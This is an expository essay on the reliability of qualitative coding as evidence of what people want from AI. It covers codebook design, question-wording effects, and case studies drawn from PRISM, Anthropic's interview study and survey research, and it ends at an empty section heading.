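# How reliable is qualitative coding as evidence of what people want from AI?

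## What qualitative coding is and why it is used to study what people want from AI

Qualitative coding means assigning category labels to pieces of text based on their content or meaning. Social scientists have long used it to analyze interviews, newspaper articles and free-text answers in questionnaires. Researchers now also commonly use it to study what people want from artificial intelligence. They ask an open question, sort the answers into categories, and report the share of respondents in each, for example that about half of people want truthful AI.

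AI developers both produce and read these findings. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, says on its *Societal Impacts* page that it uses what it learns from users to change Claude's behaviour. Whether a percentage is reliable enough to justify such changes depends on how researchers turned people's written answers into that percentage.

### One answer, from question to claim

Suppose a survey asks "What do you want from AI?" and one respondent, a woman who looks after her mother, writes: "Straight answers, and say so when you're not sure. I mostly use it to make sense of Mum's hospital letters, so please stop telling me to ask a doctor. I've asked the doctor."

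Before coding the answers, the researchers need a codebook, which lists the codes with their definitions, examples and rules for applying them. A code is a label, such as "wants truthfulness". In inductive coding, researchers build the codes from the answers by reading a few hundred and noting what recurs. Deductive coding uses codes fixed in advance, usually taken from a theory or an earlier study. Many projects mix the two. Suppose the codebook here has thirty codes, including "wants truthfulness", "wants uncertainty admitted", "wants fewer refusals" and "wants help with everyday tasks".

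A coder, who may be a person or a language model, compares the answer with the list. Under multi-label coding, which allows as many codes as apply, the carer's answer could receive all four. Under single-label coding, the coder has to decide which one thing she wants most, and she didn't say. The coder could choose truthfulness because she put it first, or fewer refusals because that is the only point on which she sounds annoyed. Either way, the count leaves out her other wishes.

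Her answer enters the dataset as a row of ones and zeros, which leaves out the hospital letters and the reason why being sent back to the doctor is no use to her. A code's prevalence is the share of respondents to whom it applies, so if the coders gave "wants truthfulness" to 430 of 1,000 respondents, its prevalence is 43%. The researchers publish this as "43% of people want AI to be truthful". A few pages later, or in some company's planning document, this has become "AI developers should put truthfulness first".

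That last step needs premises that no coder supplied. The "people" are the 1,000 who answered. The other 570 did not ask for falsehoods, and most of them presumably wrote about something else. A count of mentions doesn't measure how much people care, or show whether developers should do what most people mention. To act on the figure, a developer would also have to turn it into an alignment target, the statement or signal of desired behaviour that an AI is trained toward. The figure leaves much of that target open. For example, the carer was complaining about a model that declines to interpret a hospital letter because it might be wrong, but such a model is arguably being truthful.

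### Coders who agree and are wrong

Researchers usually check coding by having two people code the same answers independently. Inter-rater agreement is how often the two assign the same code, usually corrected for matches expected by chance. High agreement is evidence of reliability, which means that repeating the coding would give much the same result. Validity is a separate question of whether the codes capture what the researchers say they capture.

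Coders can agree perfectly and still misread what respondents want. Suppose a codebook tells coders to assign "wants truthfulness" whenever a respondent uses the word "honest", "true" or "straight". One respondent writes, "Straight answers. Not five paragraphs when one will do." Two coders following the rule would both mark truthfulness, although the respondent wanted brevity. A third coder or a language model given the same rule would repeat the mistake. Hundreds of such answers could inflate the percentage of respondents recorded as wanting truthfulness, and no disagreement between coders would reveal the error. To find the fault in the rule, someone has to reread the answers and consider what the respondents meant.

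Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar who devised a standard measure of agreement between coders, argues that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely and leave researchers uncertain what they are analysing. If two coders disagree about the carer's answer and many like it, the 43% depends partly on who did the coding.

### Two studies of what people want

Two studies published in 2026 show the method at very different scales. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) coded 1,500 answers, each a few sentences telling an imagined AI how to behave. They presented the results in June at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The answers come from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected between 22 November and 22 December 2023. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that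 they recruited English speakers through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, and the British and American samples roughly matched the census in age, gender and ethnicity.

One researcher coded all 1,500 answers. A second person independently coded a tenth of them, and a large language model coded the full set for comparison. Truthfulness was the most requested value, at 49% of respondents, followed by a broad category of helpfulness, friendship and love, at 23%. Each answer could receive more than one code, and the published counts add up to just under three requested values per respondent.

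The date of the responses affects how to interpret the 49%. Respondents wrote about a year after ChatGPT's release, and one in ten had no familiarity with language models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as "top of mind" preferences, influenced by what respondents had recently seen in the media or in their own use. A wish for accuracy may therefore be due in good part to the errors chatbots were making in late 2023.

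Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published on 18 March 2026, is more than fifty times as large. During one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude conducted the interviews, asking a set list of questions and adapting its follow-ups to the replies. It also coded the responses, giving each person one label for what they most wanted and as many labels as applied for what they feared. The most common wish was "professional excellence", at 18.8%, which covered people who hoped to hand routine tasks to AI and concentrate on more valuable work. "Personal transformation" followed at 13.7%. Anthropic uses the responses for research and to improve its models.

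The 49% and the 18.8% come from different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that people care more about truth than about work. One question was about how an AI should behave, and the other was about what it could do for the person answering. Single-label coding also makes the shares of the nine categories of wishes add up to 100%, so one share can rise only if another falls. Truthfulness is not one of the nine. The closest category in the interviews is a concern, "unreliability", which 26.7% of respondents raised, more than any other concern.

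Other researchers divide the work between people and models differently. For *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), two of its authors built codebooks from 20 answers and tested them on 30 more, then had Claude code the rest. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), an AI interviewed members of two commercial survey panels, and two trained researchers coded with a structured codebook to validate the machine's coding. Anthropic has also continued to study its own users. Its *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, covers about 2,000 of them.

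### Why ask an open question and then count the answers

Researchers can avoid coding by asking closed questions. For the first wave of its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov ask 51,993 Americans to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. But respondents couldn't choose a hope that wasn't on the list, and some may have chosen one they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

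Rating scales have a different weakness, which is that people can rate everything as important, and their ratings then reveal little about their priorities. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how important it was that a model be factual, fluent, helpful and so on. The average ratings for those three qualities all fell between 86 and 89. When the same participants had only a few sentences to write in their own words, about half mentioned truth. The written answers distinguish priorities better, but they show what came to mind, and the high ratings suggest that people who didn't mention a quality may still care about it.

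Open answers also keep people's own words, which matters because people use the same word for different things. Among those who asked for truth, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found some who wanted claims backed by expert consensus and others who wanted knowledge however unpopular it might be. A checklist with the option "truthful" would have hidden that difference. Counting answers under the code "truthful" hides it too, which is why they discuss the quotations alongside the figures. In an interview, the interviewer can also ask what lies behind a wish. Many of the people Anthropic interviewed began with productivity, then turned to their families or their free time when Claude asked what productivity would make possible for them. One worker in Colombia described being able to cook with their mother on a Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

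Researchers code answers instead of just publishing quotations partly because there can be too many answers to read. One person can read the 1,500 PRISM answers, which average 40 words each and total about 60,000, but no one can read 80,508 interviews. The stronger reason is that striking quotations mislead readers about how common something is. Anthropic's researchers found accounts of emotional support among the most affecting they encountered, yet these made up only 6% of what people said AI had already done for them. Someone who read only the quotations would have guessed a much higher share. Counts also let researchers compare countries or occupations, which they can't do from a selection of quotations.

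However, the count depends on what respondents happened to mention. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a second analysis of the same interviews, cautions that its measures have this limit and recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys that ask about the topics directly. On that view, open questions are useful for finding out what to ask, and closed questions for measuring how many people would say yes. Many published percentages from coded answers are meant to serve both purposes.

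### Three traditions that judge such work

Researchers trained in different disciplines look for different faults in these percentages. Content analysis, which developed from the study of newspapers and other mass media, treats coding as measurement. Content analysts want written rules that a stranger could apply with the same result, and they hold that coding can't be valid unless coders agree. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* attributes this demand for agreement to an assumption that each text has one correct classification, and argues against that assumption.

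Survey researchers first consider who answered and exactly what they were asked, and they think in terms of samples, weights and margins of error. For the Public Record survey, for example, Anthropic weighted the answers to match the American population and reported a national margin of sampling error of 0.6 percentage points. Similar calculations would not make the interview study reliable evidence about the general public, because its 80,508 participants were Claude users who chose to take part, and adding more volunteers would not solve that problem.

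Interpretive qualitative researchers doubt that meaning is already in a text, ready to be found and labelled. They see coding as one reader's disciplined way of thinking about the material. They judge it by the depth and openness of the reading, so a second coder's agreement may be irrelevant. They also expect coders to disclose the background and views they bring to the text. The main coder of the PRISM answers did this in an appendix. She describes her upper-class Latin American background, her training in the humanities and her distrust of universalist claims, and says she had never coded open-ended answers before.

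These traditions overlap more than their disputes suggest. *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* rejects the idea of a split between people who interpret and people who count: "All text is qualitative to begin with." Content analysts interpret too, because they have to understand an answer before they can put a number on it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale draw on all three traditions in a single paper, with agreement statistics, regressions on age, gender and region, and the coder's account of herself. The traditions differ on what to do when two careful readers understand the carer's answer differently. A content analyst will usually want to tighten the rule, while an interpretive researcher may want to report both readings.

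## How the question shapes the answers that get coded

The carer was answering a particular question, and a different question might have drawn a different answer, however a researcher reads the one she gave. Survey researchers have studied this for decades, mostly with split-ballot experiments. They divide a sample at random, give each half a different wording of the question, and compare the results. The halves differ only by chance, so a large gap has to come from the wording.

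These experiments seldom settle which wording is better. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, explain that a factual answer, such as someone's hourly wage, has a true value that a researcher could in theory look up, but an opinion does not. If two wordings give different percentages, researchers often learn little more than that the percentages depend on the wording.

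### Open and closed versions of one question

In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, two American survey researchers, asked people what they would most prefer in a job. One group answered in their own words. The other chose from a card with five options: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment.

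Kalton and Schuman report that 59.1% of the people with the card chose accomplishment and 17.2% chose advancement. In the open version, the nearest codes were "stimulating work" (21.3%) and "opportunity for promotion" (1.8%). The percentages for income and job security were almost the same in both versions. But nearly 60% of the open answers fitted none of the five options, while all but 1% of the people with the card picked one of them.

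A poor list could have caused this, so Schuman and Presser rebuilt the options from the open answers and ran two more experiments. The new options still covered only 58% of what people said unprompted, and differences between the two versions remained.

Some of the original gap probably came from the coding. Satisfaction or liking the job (17.0%) and pleasant or enjoyable work (15.4%) had separate codes. Many of the people who gave those answers would presumably have chosen accomplishment from the card, since it was the closest option. Adding both codes to "stimulating work" gives 53.7%, not far below 59.1%. The gap for advancement is harder to explain this way. People seem to choose advancement when they see it but rarely think of it by themselves.

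Men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when they chose from the card, but the open answers showed no such difference. Experienced analysts often distrust the overall percentages from opinion questions and compare groups instead, assuming that a wording shifts every group about equally. That assumption is often reasonable, but it failed here. Schuman and Presser also found indirect evidence that properly constructed closed questions sometimes classify people more accurately than open ones, so a researcher can't assume that the open version is more faithful.

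### Answers composed on the spot

People will also answer questions they have never thought about. When Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, 30% of respondents gave an opinion. Offering "no opinion" as a choice cut this to 10% or less.

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that many Americans held no real attitudes on the issues pollsters asked about. Others replied that stable attitudes can produce unstable answers if the questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman (1992) took a position between these two in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They assumed that most people have conflicting views on most political issues and answer from whatever ideas come to mind at that moment. This would explain both why people change their answers over time and why trivial changes to a questionnaire can change the results.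 Zaller later accepted that some attitudes are harder to shape than his model allowed.

On this account, someone who has just read about a chatbot inventing court cases will probably ask for truthfulness. A month later, after a chatbot has refused several of their requests, the same person may ask for fewer refusals. Both answers are true, but each is only a sample of what the person cares about.

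Hobbs and Green (2025), in *Categorizing Topics Versus Inferring Attitudes*, extend this account to open questions. They propose that a respondent starts from a general attitude, which is often hard to put into words, and then picks something more specific that is easier to say. Three people who strongly dislike the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform law, might object to "socialism", to the "individual mandate" and to a lack of "free enterprise". A coder who files these under three codes describes the answers correctly but splits one attitude into three. The carer's complaint about being sent back to the doctor may also stand in for a more general attitude. Perhaps she wants an AI to treat her as a competent adult, and next month she would express that by complaining about a disclaimer.

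If people's specific statements stand in for more general views, they should repeat the general themes more reliably than the details. Hobbs and Green tested this with 1,094 people who explained their view of the health law in 2016 and again in 2018. Respondents used common words and topics more consistently than rare ones. In a smaller 1992–1996 panel from an American election study, the most frequent hand-assigned codes also tended to be steadier over time than the rare ones.

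They also built a method for recovering the general theme. It scores each answer by how closely its words overlap with those in all the answers that contain some common word, such as "waste". The answer "they spend too much" scores high on "waste" without containing the word. These scores were more stable over time than narrow hand-assigned codes, although Hobbs and Green warn that a stable score may sometimes reflect a person's writing style rather than their views.

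This evidence is all about American politics, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on what people want from AI. If the pattern carries over, PRISM's figure of 49% asking for truthfulness is a better guide to what a second survey would find than its figure of about 1% (12 people) asking for humility.

### What silence means

A respondent may leave out a value because she doesn't care about it, because it didn't occur to her, because she ran out of room, or because she takes it for granted. The coded data show only that the value is missing, not why. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale caution that people may still want a value they didn't mention, and think it likely that some wanted features went unmentioned because AI systems already provide them.

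Only 30 of the 1,500 PRISM respondents (2%) asked for privacy. In Anthropic's Public Record survey, which named privacy as one of eight areas for possible government action on AI, 56% of Americans wanted the government to play more than a minimal role in that area. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. But the PRISM figure is probably low because few people think of privacy when asked to describe an AI's character, not because the other 98% are indifferent to what happens to their data.

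Researchers can't assume that people are satisfied with the features they don't mention, since some people evidently ask for what they already have. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale were surprised that 22% of respondents asked for politeness, because most chatbots were already polite.

The most common concern is not necessarily the most important. In Anthropic's interviews, people raised unreliability most often, but worry about jobs and the economy was the strongest predictor of how positive or negative someone was about AI overall.

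Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everyone answers open questions, and that the few who don't seem uninterested in the particular topic rather than unable to answer. This is a good reply to the objection that open questions silence inarticulate people, but it doesn't help with the carer, who answered readily and still left out most of what she wants.

### What the PRISM question put into the answers

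Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM participants to imagine instructing a language model how to behave, with principles it would follow "no matter what task" they gave it. They asked participants to describe the "characteristics, personality traits or features" it should consistently have, and said they could add behaviour or content they didn't want to see. Participants who thought the AI should act differently in different contexts, such as "professional assistance vs. storytelling", were asked to explain how. Answers were to be two to five sentences long.

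Some answers echoed the example in the question. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale gave the code "customisation" to 183 respondents, or 12%. Many of these respondents wanted a model to behave one way in "professional" settings and another in "casual" or "storytelling" ones, and the researchers note that the question had suggested this. They don't report how many of the 183 were following the suggestion. Others under the same code wanted something the example doesn't cover, such as a model that learns about its user.

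Someone who echoes the example may be sincere, because reading it may have made her realise that she does want a playful tone for stories and a sober one for work. In that case, the 12% is a fair count of people who agree with the idea once they have seen it, but a poor estimate of how many would have raised it themselves. Searching the answers for the word "storytelling" would give a rough idea of the size of the problem. A better test would be to give some participants a different example, or none, and compare their answers.

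Other parts of the question probably affected the answers too, though their effects are harder to trace. People who see the words "personality traits" will tend to name some, which may partly explain why more than a fifth of respondents mentioned friendliness and a similar share mentioned politeness. Kirk and colleagues also asked for principles that hold for every task, which favoured general virtues, such as truthfulness, over practical requests like the carer's hospital letters.

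The length limit also affects which values people mention. Answers averaged 40 words, enough for about three values, so mentioning one often meant leaving out another. Respondents also worked quickly, finishing the whole survey of roughly 20 questions in a median of 13 minutes. That is about 40 seconds per question, although the written answer presumably took longer than most.

### The magic wand and the follow-up

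According to Anthropic, the main question in its interview study was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Three participants have posted their interviews online, as *anthropic research subject #80,508*, *Interview with Claude* (2025) and *what the ai*. In all three, Claude worded the question slightly differently, asking what they would choose if AI could "help you with anything in your life". This wording steers people more toward personal wishes, because someone who would like AI to end malaria has to decide whether that counts as help in her life.

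The preceding question pointed the same way. Claude asked each of the three what they had last used a chatbot for, and they mentioned writing code, fixing a wifi problem and building software. When it then asked for their magic-wand wish, one wanted help with research and planning, another wanted an assistant to manage his communications and schedule, and the third wanted a partner for 3D modelling. All three are technical people who chose to publish their transcripts, so their wishes don't represent those of the other 80,000, and the transcripts are useful mainly as a record of what Claude asked.

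After people stated a wish, Claude asked about the hope behind it, and this follow-up moved many of them from talking about productivity to talking about life outside work. Anthropic writes that a wish to automate emails "became, in actuality, a desire to spend more time with family". The phrase "in actuality" implies that the second answer is the real one, but a person can want both fewer emails and more time with family. If an interviewer keeps asking what a wish would make possible, most practical wishes will eventually turn into time, money, health or love. The 11.1% of people placed in "time freedom" therefore depends partly on how many times Claude asked and which answer the classifier treated as the main one.

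The wording of the follow-up also varied from person to person. In *what the ai*, Claude asked for "the larger hope or vision", which is fairly neutral, and the participant talked about making indie games. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, it asked "what does that free you up to actually do?", which presupposes that the help is meant to free up time. This participant instead said he wanted to be like the conductor of a symphony, a wish about doing his work well.

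The exchange in *Interview with Claude* is more worrying. Claude suggested that "the deeper goal is to free up mental bandwidth" and asked whether that was right, and the participant said yeah. Reducing mental burden is part of Anthropic's definition of "life management", the third-largest category of wishes. The suggestion probably did no harm here, because the participant had already said he wanted to be more organised and stop worrying about forgetting things, and he went on to talk about his ADHD. With a vaguer respondent, though, Claude could have supplied the phrase that a classifier, also built on Claude, would later use to label the interview.

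Researchers can measure this kind of influence by randomising the follow-up questions. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* compares three groups, which get no follow-ups, requests for confirmation, or requests to elaborate. Using the same design for the magic-wand question would show how many people move from work to family because Claude asked a follow-up.

### Wishes before worries

Claude asked about concerns only after people had described their wish and an experience that seemed like a step toward it. It then asked whether AI might be developed in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", so people were looking for threats to something they had just described.

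This matters most for the study's main argument, that hope and fear about AI exist within the same person and don't divide people into camps. Anthropic tested the argument on five pairs of benefits and harms, such as emotional support and emotional dependence. For that pair, 16% of people mentioned the benefit, 12% mentioned the harm and 22% mentioned at least one, so about 6% mentioned both. If the two were unrelated, about 2% would have. Across the five pairs, people mentioned both the benefit and the harm 1.6 to 3.0 times as often as they would have if the two were unrelated.

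Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the order of the questions may have encouraged people to dwell on tensions, and that some people may have put in less effort by the time they were asked about their concerns. But they argue that the order can't explain the whole result. If it did, they would expect a roughly uniform effect across the five pairs and different groups of people, but the effect they found was uneven.

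The uniformity they expect is doubtful, because question order is known to affect some answers and not others. Kalton and Schuman describe two experiments, one on abortion and one on driving standards, that each paired a general question with a more specific one. Changing the order affected only the answers to the general question. In many other experiments, order made no difference.

The question's wording is also likely to affect some answers in these interviews more than others. Asking what would be contrary to a person's vision prompts them to name its downside, and some visions have a more obvious downside than others. Someone who has just described AI as a comfort at three in the morning can easily think of dependence, but someone who hopes to start a business with AI is less likely to think next of losing a job to it. The emotional pair had the strongest link and the economic pair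 the weakest, a pattern that either the wording or real ambivalence would produce.

Some people say more than others, and talkative people mention more benefits and more harms. This effect could be the same size for every pair and still fit the figures, provided it was no larger than the smallest of the five. Suppose three in eight participants answered too briefly to mention either the benefit or the harm in a pair, while the rest mentioned each independently. The benefit and harm would then appear together 1.6 times as often as chance predicts, even if nobody felt torn. Pairs with higher ratios would still need another explanation.

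The researchers have a better argument based on which concerns people raised. Those who valued emotional support worried more about becoming dependent than about losing access to it. The question allowed either answer, since losing access would also have been contrary to their vision. This is reasonable evidence that the ambivalence is real, at least for emotional support. To find out how much of the rest comes from the order of the questions, Anthropic could have asked half of its 80,508 participants about their concerns first.

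### Two sets of hopes and fears from the end of 2025

Around the time of the interviews, Anthropic asked Americans closed questions about their hopes and fears through YouGov, and the results look very different.

| | Public Record survey | Claude interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries |
| When | 1 November to 11 December 2025 | One week in December 2025 |
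| How people gave their hopes | Top three from a list of 17 | Own words, one label each |
| Result | 48% curing diseases | 9.4% societal transformation |
| How people gave their worries | Rated 20 possible harms | Own words, several labels possible |
| Result | 64% job loss | 22.3% jobs and the economy |

Part of the difference in hopes comes from the number of options and how many of them each person could be counted under. If each person picked three of 17 options and the picks were spread evenly, each option would get 17.6%, while nine categories with one label per person would average about 11%. But curing diseases got almost three times its even share, while societal transformation got slightly less than an even share and came sixth of nine, even though it covers poverty, climate and inequality as well as disease.

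The wording probably explains much of the rest. YouGov's respondents chose among hopes for AI in general, while Claude asked people about help in their own lives. A woman might put a cure for Alzheimer's first on YouGov's list and still answer Claude's magic wand question by asking for help with her accounts. Claude also opened the three published interviews by asking people not to share private information "such as health details". The precaution was sensible, and many participants talked about illness anyway, but it can't have encouraged people to say they hoped AI would cure them.

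The format and the population could also matter. Curing diseases is an appealing item on any list, and people who use Claude for work may think of work first. Anthropic's announcement of the survey results doesn't break the hopes down by how much people use AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the list, the wording or the people surveyed.

For job loss, the announcement does break down worry by AI use. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% were worried, compared with 70% of people who don't use AI at all. In the interviews, the figure for North America alone was 24.6%. Comparing the daily users with the North American interviewees, a somewhat similar group, shrinks the gap from about 42 percentage points to about 29. By this adjustment, differences in who was asked account for less than a third of the gap. The adjustment is rough because daily users of AI at work are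 not the same people as Claude users, and neither group is the same as Claude users who volunteer for an interview.

No adjustment can correct for the part of the population difference that comes from volunteering. *anthropic research subject #80,508* describes an invitation in the Claude app to talk about "Your vision for the future of AI". People with no such vision, or an entirely bleak one, had less reason to accept. The mix of countries matters much less. Giving the study's twelve world regions equal weight would only lower the figure for jobs and the economy from 22.3% to 20.6%. YouGov's respondents had also volunteered, by joining its panel, and weighting by age, gender, education, ethnicity and state can't guarantee that they feel the same way about AI as other Americans.

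The remaining 29 points or so have several possible causes that we can't separate with these data. YouGov's respondents saw job loss on a list, while the people Claude interviewed had to think of it. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", the second of five points on the scale, so the 64% includes people with mild worries they might never bring up in conversation. Claude asked only about what would go against people's visions or values, and only after they had talked about their hopes. Reading a list of harms may also create some of the worry being measured. Clearer Thinking checked for this in an American study where people rated 16 concerns about AI, by asking about their general level of concern again at the end.

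The two studies agree more on which worries are common than on how common they are. Job loss ranked first among the 20 harms in the survey and second among the concerns in the interviews.

A split ballot would separate most of these explanations. YouGov could ask a random half of its panel Claude's open questions and give the other half the lists, so that both groups came from the same population. Anthropic could do the same with its own users. If about 25% of ordinary Americans also mentioned jobs in answer to the open questions, most of the gap would come from how people were asked.

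## How the codebook decides what can be found

Researchers can report what percentage of people want something only if the codebook has a code for it. The carer wants an AI to say when it isn't sure. If there is a code for admitting uncertainty, her answer is included in a count that a developer could act on. If there isn't, the coder has to put it under a related code, such as truthfulness or caution, and readers of the results can't tell that anyone asked for an AI that admits uncertainty.

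### Building a codebook

Researchers begin by choosing the unit, the piece of text that receives the codes. Krippendorff distinguishes it from the context, the surrounding text that coders may consult when coding it. If the unit is the whole answer, the carer counts once under each code that applies. If the unit is the sentence, she contributes three units while someone more talkative contributes ten, so the percentages are shares of sentences, not of people. Coders also rely heavily on context when units are short. They would find no wish in "I've asked the doctor" without reading the sentence before it.

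Researchers can develop codes from the answers themselves, which is called inductive coding, or take them from an existing list. Inductive codes fit what people wrote, but they are hard to compare across studies because another team reading other answers would have drawn up a different list. Codes fixed in advance make comparison easier and stop researchers from inventing a code for every striking answer, but they may include many distinctions that respondents never make and miss something they mention often.

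Each code then needs a definition that a stranger could apply. MacQueen, McLellan and colleagues (1998), who worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, set out a widely used format in *Codebook Development for Team-Based Qualitative Analysis*. Each entry has six parts, and an entry for one of the carer's wishes might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | Wants truthfulness |
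| Brief definition | Wants what the AI says to be true |
| Full definition | The respondent asks for accurate statements, or asks the AI not to invent or distort facts |
| When to use | Requests for facts, accuracy or correct information, in any wording |
| When not to use | Requests for short or blunt answers; requests to admit uncertainty, which have their own code |
| Example | "Don't make things up" |

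The fifth part would have stopped coders from marking "Straight answers. Not five paragraphs when one will do" as a wish for truth. It also shows that the carer's response is ambiguous, because "straight answers" could mean accurate ones or blunt ones. The team has to decide what coders should do when they can't tell, and that decision will apply to every similar answer in the dataset.

In the procedure MacQueen and her colleagues describe, one or two people draft the list of codes and the whole team reviews it. They then draft and review the definitions in the same way. Next, two or more coders code the same text and compare their results, and they repeat the comparison from time to time. MacQueen and her colleagues use several coders partly to check the reliability and validity of the coding, and on some projects because there is too much text for one person.

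When coders disagree, the team may rewrite a definition, add an exclusion, or merge two codes that nobody can tell apart. After each change, the team has to recheck the answers it coded under the old rule. Eventually it freezes the codebook and codes everything with the final version. Testing that version requires answers the coders haven't discussed, because coders who have spent a week arguing about the same fifty answers will probably agree on them whatever the rules are.

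Once the coding is finished, researchers can merge two codes by combining their columns in the dataset, but they can't split a code without rereading the answers. This is a good reason to start with narrow codes.

### The Chief Justice and the "main guy"

One bad coding rule can distort a finding for years. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of American voters, tested political knowledge by naming public figures and asking what job each held. In 2000 one of the names was William Rehnquist, then the Chief Justice. The codebook gave attempted answers one code if they correctly identified him as Chief Justice of the Supreme Court and another if the identification was "incomplete or wrong".

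Interviewers scored the answers on the spot and coded only 10.5% of respondents as correct. The political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira criticised the scoring rules in an article quoted in the blog post *Knowledge about the Supreme Court* (2009). Interviewers marked someone incorrect for calling Rehnquist a Supreme Court judge and the "main guy" there, but they accepted "Chief Justice of the U.S. Supreme Court", even though the official title is Chief Justice of the United States.

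Political scientists who later reread the 2000 answers found that only 8% included the words "chief justice" together with "Supreme Court" or "United States". They judged another 25% to be nearly correct. If both groups were counted as knowing who Rehnquist was, the share would be about a third of respondents, compared with about one in ten in the official figure.

Gibson and Caldeira concluded that the image of a public ignorant about its courts "most likely undercredits ordinary people". Part of their argument was about whether to use open questions at all. When a 2003 survey asked people to pick the Chief Justice from a list of names, 63% chose Rehnquist. That is an easier task, and the results depend on the other names offered. In surveys of this kind, anywhere from 28% to 69% of Americans identified his successor, John Roberts. So 63% isn't the true level of knowledge either, and the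 coding rule explains only the increase from about 10% to about 33%.

The label "incomplete or wrong" was accurate, but analysts mistakenly treated everyone under it as ignorant. Those who worked only from the coded data could not separate the half-informed from the uninformed. Grouping them together also makes it harder to compare people who understand the Court with those who don't, which Gibson and Caldeira needed to do to learn whether understanding the Court goes with greater loyalty to it.

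In *Harder Than It Looks*, DeBell (2013) found that for two decades the election studies had coded such answers in ways that were neither reliable nor replicable. He proposed formal rules with a stated reason for thinking they measure knowledge, several coders working independently, and recognition of partly correct answers, which would fix the "incomplete or wrong" code. Researchers who study what people want from AI have a harder job, because they can't look up what a respondent meant by "honest" the way a coder can look up Rehnquist's title.

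### A theory of human values applied to chatbots

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale began coding the PRISM answers inductively. One researcher read all 1,500 answers and tried out provisional codes on 400. The two then looked for an existing list and chose ValueCompass, a framework for comparing the values of people and language models. It is based on social psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts basic human values into types such as security, achievement and benevolence. Researchers have used the theory in many cultures, and ValueCompass covered more of what the respondents mentioned than the alternatives, which included scales for how human a machine seems.

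The researchers added two codes, one for simulating a human and one for seeking a relationship with the user. They also expanded Pleasure to include humour, changed Social Order into a code about AI guardrails, and expanded Influential to cover bias as well as attempts to influence users. For each value, the coder recorded whether the respondent wanted it, rejected it, or had mixed or unclear views.

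The finished list has 51 codes and divides some topics finely even though respondents said little about them. Schwartz's four main headings contain 39 of the codes, including forgiveness, honouring elders and earning money for the AI's developers. Ten of the 51 codes received no requests, and another 19 received between one and 12 each. The 12 codes under two further headings, usability and human-likeness, account for half of all requests.

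The codebook has no code for brevity or style of language. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale accept this because they were interested in higher-level instructions. Wishes for concise answers went under Interpretability, along with wishes for clear language. That is reasonable for a study of values, but the published percentages would not help a company decide how long its chatbot's replies should be, even though some respondents had asked for concise answers.

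The number of codes also affects one of the study's main findings, that different people want different things. The evidence is that fewer than a quarter of respondents requested any one value other than truthfulness. But these percentages are low partly because the list of codes is long. Respondents made about 2.8 requests each, so with 51 codes, an average of 5% of respondents requested each one. If the same requests were sorted into ten broad codes, the average could be as high as 28%. The codes that some people requested and others rejected are better evidence of disagreement. Human-likeness, for example, had 131 requests and 76 rejections.

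### Codes that overlap, and codes that cover too much

The published definitions appear in the prompt for the language model that coded the answers for comparison. Most are a single line, with no rules about when not to use a code, and several overlap.

"Be helpful" is a typical request under two of the codes. Helpful Friendship Love means supporting others and acting kindly, while Utility means solving human problems effectively. Someone who wrote only "be helpful" could have meant either, so the coder had to guess or assign both. The second human coder also consistently understood Helpful Friendship Love differently from the first.

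The carer's wish for an AI that says when it isn't sure would go under both Prudent (18%) and Interpretability (19%). Prudent means analysing information critically, and the coder also used it for requests that the AI ask clarifying questions or consider several viewpoints. Interpretability means being easy to understand, "including having appropriate confidence levels". Another version of the prompt, also in the appendix, lacks that phrase. Adding it created much of the overlap, but the authors don't list it among their three changes to existing codes.

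They describe requests to admit uncertainty as "quite common" but give no figure. If the coder always gave such answers both codes, their share can't exceed Prudent's 18%, and it could be far lower. This may be the most useful number missing from the study for a developer, because training a model to express doubt is a more specific task than training it to be prudent.

National Security Family has a different problem, which is that it covers too much. Its definition is "keep people free from danger or threat", and 21% of respondents asked for it. They included people who wanted warnings before violent or sexual content, people who didn't want AI to help terrorists, and people who wanted human safety put first. Five mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and one mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. People could cite the 21% as support for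 causes as different as preventing human extinction and reducing swearing.

The definitions of Truthful (49%) and Honest (9%) are hard to tell apart. Truthful means relying on "accurate, verifiable facts", and Honest means being "truthful in words and actions". The two can differ, since an AI can sincerely report something false or mislead with true statements. But the prompt's only worked example codes a respondent who wants AI "to tell the truth" as Truthful, although the definition of Honest fits at least as well. The same example also codes the respondent as rejecting ambition and quotes a sentence that isn't in the sample answer, presumably just to show what a negative code looks like. An example for each pair of codes that is hard to tell apart would have helped the coder more.

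### Which headlines would change

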